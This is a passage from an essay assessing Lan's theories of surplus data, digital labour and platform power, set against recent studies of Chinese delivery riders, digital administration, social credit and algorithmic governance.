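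However, direct exchange between data and data is already common in business. When someone opens a web page, advertisers' software often bids for the ad space on it, and the auction ends before the page has finished loading. No human takes part, and the exchange serves the profits of the companies that run it. So removing the human subject cannot be what makes inter-objectivity liberating. Whether it is liberating depends on what the algorithms are for, which somebody has to decide. Lan's essay ends with human beings, who stop being anonymous souls once they find the path to surplus data.

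Weidong Ji, a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, starts from the opposite principle. In a 2025 article on the metaverse, Ji bases digital order on inter-subjectivity, the relations between subjects who interact and communicate. Ji sees online relations and the existing legal order as embedded in each other. This approach is better suited to ordinary disputes, because a seller whose account has stopped working needs another person, or a court, to hear the complaint.

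### Who would build the new platform?

Lan writes that nobody can defeat digital platforms through digital platforms, since both belong to the same system. Yet a few paragraphs later Lan calls for "a new discourse, a new platform, and a new calendar". These claims need not conflict. Lan may have meant only that a rival video app would leave the system intact if it also ranked clips by how long they hold people's attention. A platform with different basic protocols might still change the system.

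The practical problem is harder, because a new platform needs servers, programmers and money, and it would need access to its competitors' machines to reach surplus data. Lan doesn't say who would build or own the platform.

Lan's earlier remedy of sharing is part of an answer. According to the Fudan survey, Lan later extended it to returning the whole data network to the people whose activity makes it up. Users would then own the new platform together, but they would still have to agree on its algorithms, and a majority might vote to keep the feed they already had. In a paper on AI and socialism, Lan asked whether highly intelligent computation could simulate a socialist outcome using large amounts of collected data and feedback. Someone would have to run that simulation, and they would probably need to collect more data. Public control would not necessarily mean less measurement, since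 in the 2020 article on morality Lan was willing to trust educators with digital portraits of people's thinking.

Ji expects the way the metaverse is ordered to change through consumer sovereignty and "distributed autonomous organizations", whose members govern themselves through rules written into shared software. This at least identifies possible owners. The "accelerationists" Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek propose another route, in which the left embraces the forces that capitalism has developed. According to the survey, Lan thought it was still unknown whether their strategy could break the hold of digital capitalism. The call for a new platform suggests Lan was moving closer to them by 2023, despite the warning about fighting platforms with platforms.

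### When stored data finds a use

Lan gives no figure or source for the claim that most stored data stays unused. The claim is plausible for algorithms that rank posts and place advertisements, which need only some of what a platform records. But companies have a reason to keep the rest, because they may find a use for it later.

An obvious use for old comments is training AI models. A language model learns statistical patterns from very large amounts of text, so even a comment that nobody read and no advertiser would pay for can be useful in training. The company can use the comment without Benjamin's new calendar if it has computing power and either permission or the willingness to proceed without permission. *Qiusuo* published Lan's essay within a few months of ChatGPT's release, before this possibility was widely understood.

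Each company would have to be checked separately to establish how much of its stored data it reused this way in 2025 and 2026. Privacy law, terms of service and filters for low-quality text can all exclude some of it. But the possibility of reuse shows that whether a record is "surplus" depends on the algorithms a company currently uses, which it can change at any time.

The effect on Lan's hope depends on which description of surplus data is right. If surplus data is whatever the algorithms do not use, then each new use shrinks it, and the platforms may reach it before any archaeologist does. If it is what the algorithms cannot digest, some of it may survive, but Lan can no longer cite full servers as proof that it exists.

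Lan has a better defence in Benjamin's interest in particular things. Training a model on a forgotten diary doesn't usually lead anyone to read the diary. It makes tiny changes to the numbers inside the model, which are mixed with changes from millions of other texts, much as one passenger's taxi rides are absorbed into general data. On this view, surplus data is what gets lost when a system uses a record only as part of a pattern, so the diary can remain surplus even after the company has trained on it. Someone would still have to find it and read it. Language models could help people find it, since they can search huge collections by meaning as well as by keyword, but the company that holds the diary decides who may search.

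## 2023 to 2026: what the account says about companies and states

A company that holds people's records can also shape how they work and what they earn. Lan argued this most fully in two 2021 articles, one on digital labour and one on how workers might act together again. Both circulate in unofficial English translations. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 examine similar kinds of power in companies and government offices, focusing mainly on China. None of them cites Lan, so they are useful for comparison but are not responses to Lan's work.

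### When shopping becomes work

In the digital labour article, Lan argues that nothing in an activity itself makes it labour. A girl making a crown of flowers is working if she makes it in a workshop, but not if she makes it for her own hair. In the workshop, the division of labour has separated one activity from the rest of her life and given it power over the others. In Lan's reading of Marx, activities that produced value under industrial capitalism were labour, and the rest were leisure.

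Platforms have added a second distinction, between activities that leave usable data and those that do not. Lan gives the example of buying radishes. Buying them at a market in the 1980s was only consumption. A shopper who orders them through an app also leaves a record, and growers can use tens of thousands of such records to decide how many radishes to plant next season. This makes the shopper's order digital labour. An accidental sneeze is not digital labour, because Apple's Siri cannot extract data from it.

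The sneeze example shows how unstable this line is. A phone that counted sneezes for a health app would turn them into labour, so a company could enlarge its workforce by adding a sensor. Chen and Lan use a stricter test, under which labour is productive only if it makes something useful within capitalist production and its purpose is surplus value. They also repeat Marx's warning against calling every activity with a result productive. They still conclude that digital labour is productive, but they do not show how much of a platform's profit comes from the shopper and how much from its engineers, suppliers and drivers.

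Once the records join a network that collects, analyses and exchanges them, the network becomes what Lan calls an alien force over the people who supply it. Activities that cannot enter it gradually become invisible. Lan wants critics to expose the arrangement that sorts activities, and doesn't recommend hiding from the network. To show what lies behind the screen, Lan cites the British scholar David W. Hill, who found that Amazon's customers see only their own clicks and not the work that producers, warehouses and delivery firms do to bring the parcel.

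It is less clear how far this power extends over other kinds of capital. Lan writes that production directed by data far exceeds, in efficiency and control, anything money and finance could mobilise. Chen and Lan more cautiously argue that the digital mode of production works alongside the industrial and financial modes and has not replaced them. Neither article has figures that would settle the question. The radish example supports Chen and Lan's view, since a platform that guides what growers plant still depends on those growers, and they still need credit.

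### Prizes and piece rates

The essay on collectivity explains how platforms make money from people they do not employ. In the 1990s, internet users typed an address and went where they liked, but now they go through apps. Lan thinks a shop that stays off Taobao or JD.com, two Chinese shopping platforms, will struggle to survive. A platform that shops depend on in this way can charge rent. Lan borrows Žižek's example of Microsoft, which made its software a near-universal standard and then collected money from everyone who needed it.

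Platforms also profit from what users make. Here Lan follows the American political theorist Jodi Dean, who argues that prizes are replacing wages. A wage exploits workers, but unlike a prize, it also ties the employer to them and gives a union something to defend. Li Ziqi, a Chinese video maker, earned a substantial income from YouTube, while most people who upload videos earn nothing and the company still gets their work. Dean's figures show the same pattern on Twitter, where the singer Katy Perry had 94 million followers and most users had no more than two hundred.

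This describes video makers well, but many platform workers are paid for every job. *The limits of the digital gig economy* (Devellennes and He, 2026) examines riders who deliver food for the Chinese company Meituan. It applies Marx's 1844 account of alienation to existing surveys and press reports, without new fieldwork. In a national survey it cites, riders worked an average of 6.4 days a week and 9.8 hours a day, and about 37% worked more than ten hours a day.

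Meituan's riders can choose when to log on, but the company ranks them from Bronze to Champion by punctuality, customer ratings, order volume and service. High-ranking riders get first access to orders, and low-ranking riders get distant or poorly paid ones. This system combines a piece rate with a contest for the next job, which is close to Deleuze's picture of a company that turns workers into rivals. Lan treats wages and prizes as alternatives and so leaves out this combination, although Lan's later use of Simone Weil on piece rates partly fills the gap.

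The ranking also steers people without anyone giving an order. Devellennes and He retell a 2021 press report about a rider in Guangzhou whom a customer insulted and slapped. The rider took off his helmet, bowed and apologised because he feared a complaint and the loss of his account. Meituan let customers rate riders, so the customer did a manager's supervising without pay. The report shows how a rating can work as a threat, though a single report cannot show how common such scenes are.

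Lan thinks these conditions make collective resistance nearly impossible, and compares platform users to prisoners who walked into solitary cells voluntarily. Devellennes and He agree that competition isolates the riders, but note that riders in some cities have tried to organise through WeChat groups, mutual aid networks and unions.

### Who would run digital socialism?

Lan's earlier papers proposed sharing the data as a remedy, but the essay on collectivity proposes a political party. Lan describes a dispute between theorists such as Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who rely on spontaneous, leaderless movements, and others such as Badiou and Dean, who want a disciplined organisation. By 2017 even Hardt and Negri accepted that a movement needs leaders for tactics, though not for strategy. Lan ends closer to Badiou and Dean, writing that only a Communist Party can unite isolated people.

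Chen and Lan call instead for a transition from digital capitalism to "digital socialism", in which society would use the new technology while continually changing its relations of production to suit it. They don't say whether a ministry, a party, cooperatives or users would hold the data.

In the radish example, a public body could use the same purchase records to plan planting, and might waste less food than competing companies do. But somebody would have to decide whether growers must follow the plan, whether officials may see what each household bought, and who pays the growers when the forecast is wrong. Common ownership would not settle these questions. Neither would a party, because one that led the revolt against the platforms and then governed their data would itself need outside oversight.

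Lan's own writings contain the start of an answer. In the digital labour article, Lan quotes with approval Nick Srnicek's comparison of data to oil, a raw material that companies extract and refine. But Chen and Lan reject the comparison as highly misleading because it makes data look like a natural resource that is free to take. States often claim the oil under their territory. If data is a product of human activity, the people who produced it have a stronger claim to it than the state does. Chen and Lan do not draw this conclusion, which would favour some form of control by users and workers.

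Devellennes and He propose such a form, the platform cooperative, whose members own the platform and can all see its data, algorithms and rules. They list existing examples, including CoopCycle in France and the American cleaning service Up&Go. Their main case, however, is a strike against the delivery company Deliveroo, which planned in August 2016 to replace its London riders' pay of £7 an hour plus £1 an order with £3.75 an order and no guaranteed minimum. Hundreds of riders switched off the app at peak times. After the first protest faded, the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain took up the campaign. Deliveroo agreed not to impose the new system unilaterally and to run a limited one-month trial with guaranteed pay.

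The strike is good evidence that riders can use their phones to organise, though Devellennes and He admit that it did not change Deliveroo's basic employment practices. The strike offers little evidence about cooperatives. The article's abstract calls the union a "cooperative platform", but it was a trade union bargaining with a company that kept its app. It remains unclear how a cooperative would set delivery fees or compete with a company that can afford to lose money for years.

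### Which states does the critique name?

The essay on collectivity deals mostly with Western governments and crises. Lan discusses Occupy Wall Street, the French Yellow Vests, Brexit and Donald Trump's "America First" policy, and contrasts the "vicious circle" of the major Western countries with a China that is building socialism. But Lan discusses both Chinese platforms (Tencent, Didi, Meituan and Alibaba) and American ones (Facebook and Amazon), and says that such companies monopolise the digital mode of production.

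So the critique covers Chinese companies but not the Chinese government. This creates a theoretical problem, because Chen and Lan say that capitalist class relations dominate society in "the Western world". If capitalism produces platform monopoly, they need to explain why Meituan looks so much like Deliveroo. They could answer that the Chinese state directs capital towards other ends, but then they would have to describe how it does this and test whether it works.

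Lan's use of "bare life" also draws attention away from the state. For Agamben, a sovereign creates bare life by suspending the law. In the essay, Lan applies the term to poor and insecure workers whom the media never show. Their situation may be desperate, but no official has suspended the law, so this usage leaves out Agamben's question of who acted and under what authority. Chen and Lan mention only in passing that government agencies rely on data for their decisions.

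Wang Xixin (2025), in *Digital Administration and New Logic for the Allocation of Administrative Power*, supplies much of what is missing. Wang is a law professor at Peking University, and the article is a legal analysis of Chinese administration with comparisons from abroad. In an office that ran on paper, the file showed who had decided what. In a digital one, whoever controls the data and the software can change what other officials do without any legal power over them. Wang calls this the "data control effect", and describes it in three directions:

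- **Outwards, to companies.** Private contractors build and maintain the systems, so their technicians carry out much of what officials nominally decide.
- **Up and down the hierarchy.** A higher department can write its policy into an approvals platform and so bind the local offices that use it. When an automated system fails, some local staff have to ask a higher level to fix it.
- **Across departments.** Several regulators can see the same company's violations at once and all act on them, which blurs who is responsible. An office that collects everyone's data gains influence over the rest.

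Wang fears that powers fixed by law will give way to powers fixed by data. Lan's theory of platforms would predict the first of these shifts, because companies own the systems. Ownership does not explain the other two, which take place inside the state, where one public office can gain power over another without either making a profit.

Social credit is a useful test of how much detail a theory of algorithmic power needs. The term covers Chinese schemes that record how trustworthy people and companies are. Wang Xixin says the official system combines many sources of data to score individuals and businesses. Zhou and Huang (2026), in *The Third Realm Attribute of Digital Power*, say it relies on formal records such as court judgments and administrative penalties. They contrast it with commercial credit systems, which track the behaviour of over a hundred million users and update their scores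 in real time. The difference matters to anyone with a bad record, because a person can appeal against a judgment but may never learn which purchase lowered a commercial score.

### Power without a command

Zhou and Huang, two legal scholars in Chongqing, think digital power is neither public nor private. They call it an "intermediate power" within a "third realm", the space that data, algorithms and platform rules create. They borrow the idea of a third realm from the historian Philip Huang, who used it for dispute settlement in Qing China that fell somewhere between the village and the formal court.

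Their best example is a housing estate where the face-recognition gate stops opening for residents who owe management fees. This punishes the residents without any order or legal document. The gate closely resembles Guattari's electronic card, and it clearly illustrates the power that Lan attributes to the data network, which needs no commander.

Zhou and Huang then say that the technical system itself, rather than the government or the management company, exercises this power. This goes too far, because people decided to connect the fee records to the gate and people can disconnect them. Saying that the system holds the power gives the management company an excuse. Lan's picture of people as marionettes of a data apparatus also risks excusing those responsible, although Lan can point to the owners who profit.

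Wang Xixin handles responsibility better, partly by comparing legal systems. According to Wang, Danish administrative law treats outsourced programming as a technical matter if the programmers cannot decide any legal questions. A public body needs explicit statutory authority if it can neither understand nor control how the software reaches decisions about citizens. Two identical programs could therefore be lawful in one office and unlawful in another, which a theory limited to capital and algorithms would not explain.

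The proposed remedies differ in the same way. Wang wants legislators to identify who has gained power through data, then either give them legal authority with duties attached or take the power away. Each official would use a named account that logs every action, and the controls would be strictest where basic rights are affected. Zhou and Huang want "intermediate rights" and duties to balance intermediate power. They do not say which court or agency would enforce these rights and duties, so the resident at the gate would not know where to complain.

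### When the data is wrong

Lan mostly describes data systems that work, such as the platform that predicts demand and gets the radishes delivered. In this account, the harm lies in who controls the process. But a system can also hurt people by being wrong. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Paradoxes and Paradigm Shifts in the Logical Presuppositions of Algorithmic Governance*, explain how errors arise when governments rely on algorithms. A government database splits each resident into separate attributes, much like Deleuze's "dividual", and officials assume that the pieces add up to the real person. Some people and values never become data. Even a good statistical pattern gives only a probability, which may not hold for a particular person.

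Predictions can also create their own evidence. Zhang and Li use the example of predictive policing, in which software uses past arrests to decide where to send officers:

1. The software wrongly marks a quiet district as high-risk.
2. The police send more patrols there.
3. The extra officers notice more offences and make more arrests.
4. The arrests seem to confirm the prediction, and they enter the data for the next one.

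This is a serious problem for Lan's hope that a socialist society could plan with data. Public ownership of the software would not break the loop, because the false figures come from the way the police use the predictions. Someone would have to check the district's figures by another method, such as a survey of victims.

Zhang and Li's own remedy is to "re-politicise" algorithms. They argue that choices about design and use are political whenever they affect who gets what, so the people affected should take part in them and the public should be able to oversee them. They acknowledge that many people do not know an algorithm is dealing with them, that weaker groups may have little say in any discussion, and that publishing how a system works may help people to game it. They describe their study as conceptual rather than an examination of particular systems, so it cannot show how well such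 participation would work.

Re-politicising fits Lan's critique well, because both start from the view that software is not neutral. It is also more specific than digital socialism about who should take part. But neither would help someone who needs a wrong decision reversed quickly. Wang Xixin comes closer by proposing that agencies explain algorithmic decisions and keep records that identify who is responsible. Wang also supports public-interest cases and supervision by prosecutors, because suing is expensive and one judgment rarely repairs a faulty system.

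### How other Marxists place Lan

Liu and Guo, in *Capital Valorization, Labor Alienation, and Algorithmic Power*, show how Lan's work has entered the wider Chinese debate. They name Lan and Wu Jing as the representatives of critics who analyse digital labour through Marxist political economy, and put Tong Xin and Wu Dingming in a separate group that works from biopolitics. The division is odd because Lan spent years joining the two approaches. It suggests that Lan's account of labour has spread further than digital biopolitics, at least among writers on this subject. Liu and Guo also repeat, almost word for word, Lan's claim that a data-based principle of production has emerged.

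Liu and Guo's one criticism is that Chinese research still needs to do more on how to overcome the limits of digital capital and bring capital under control. They direct this at the whole field rather than at Lan in particular, but it also applies to Lan, since Chen and Lan's digital socialism has no institutions yet.
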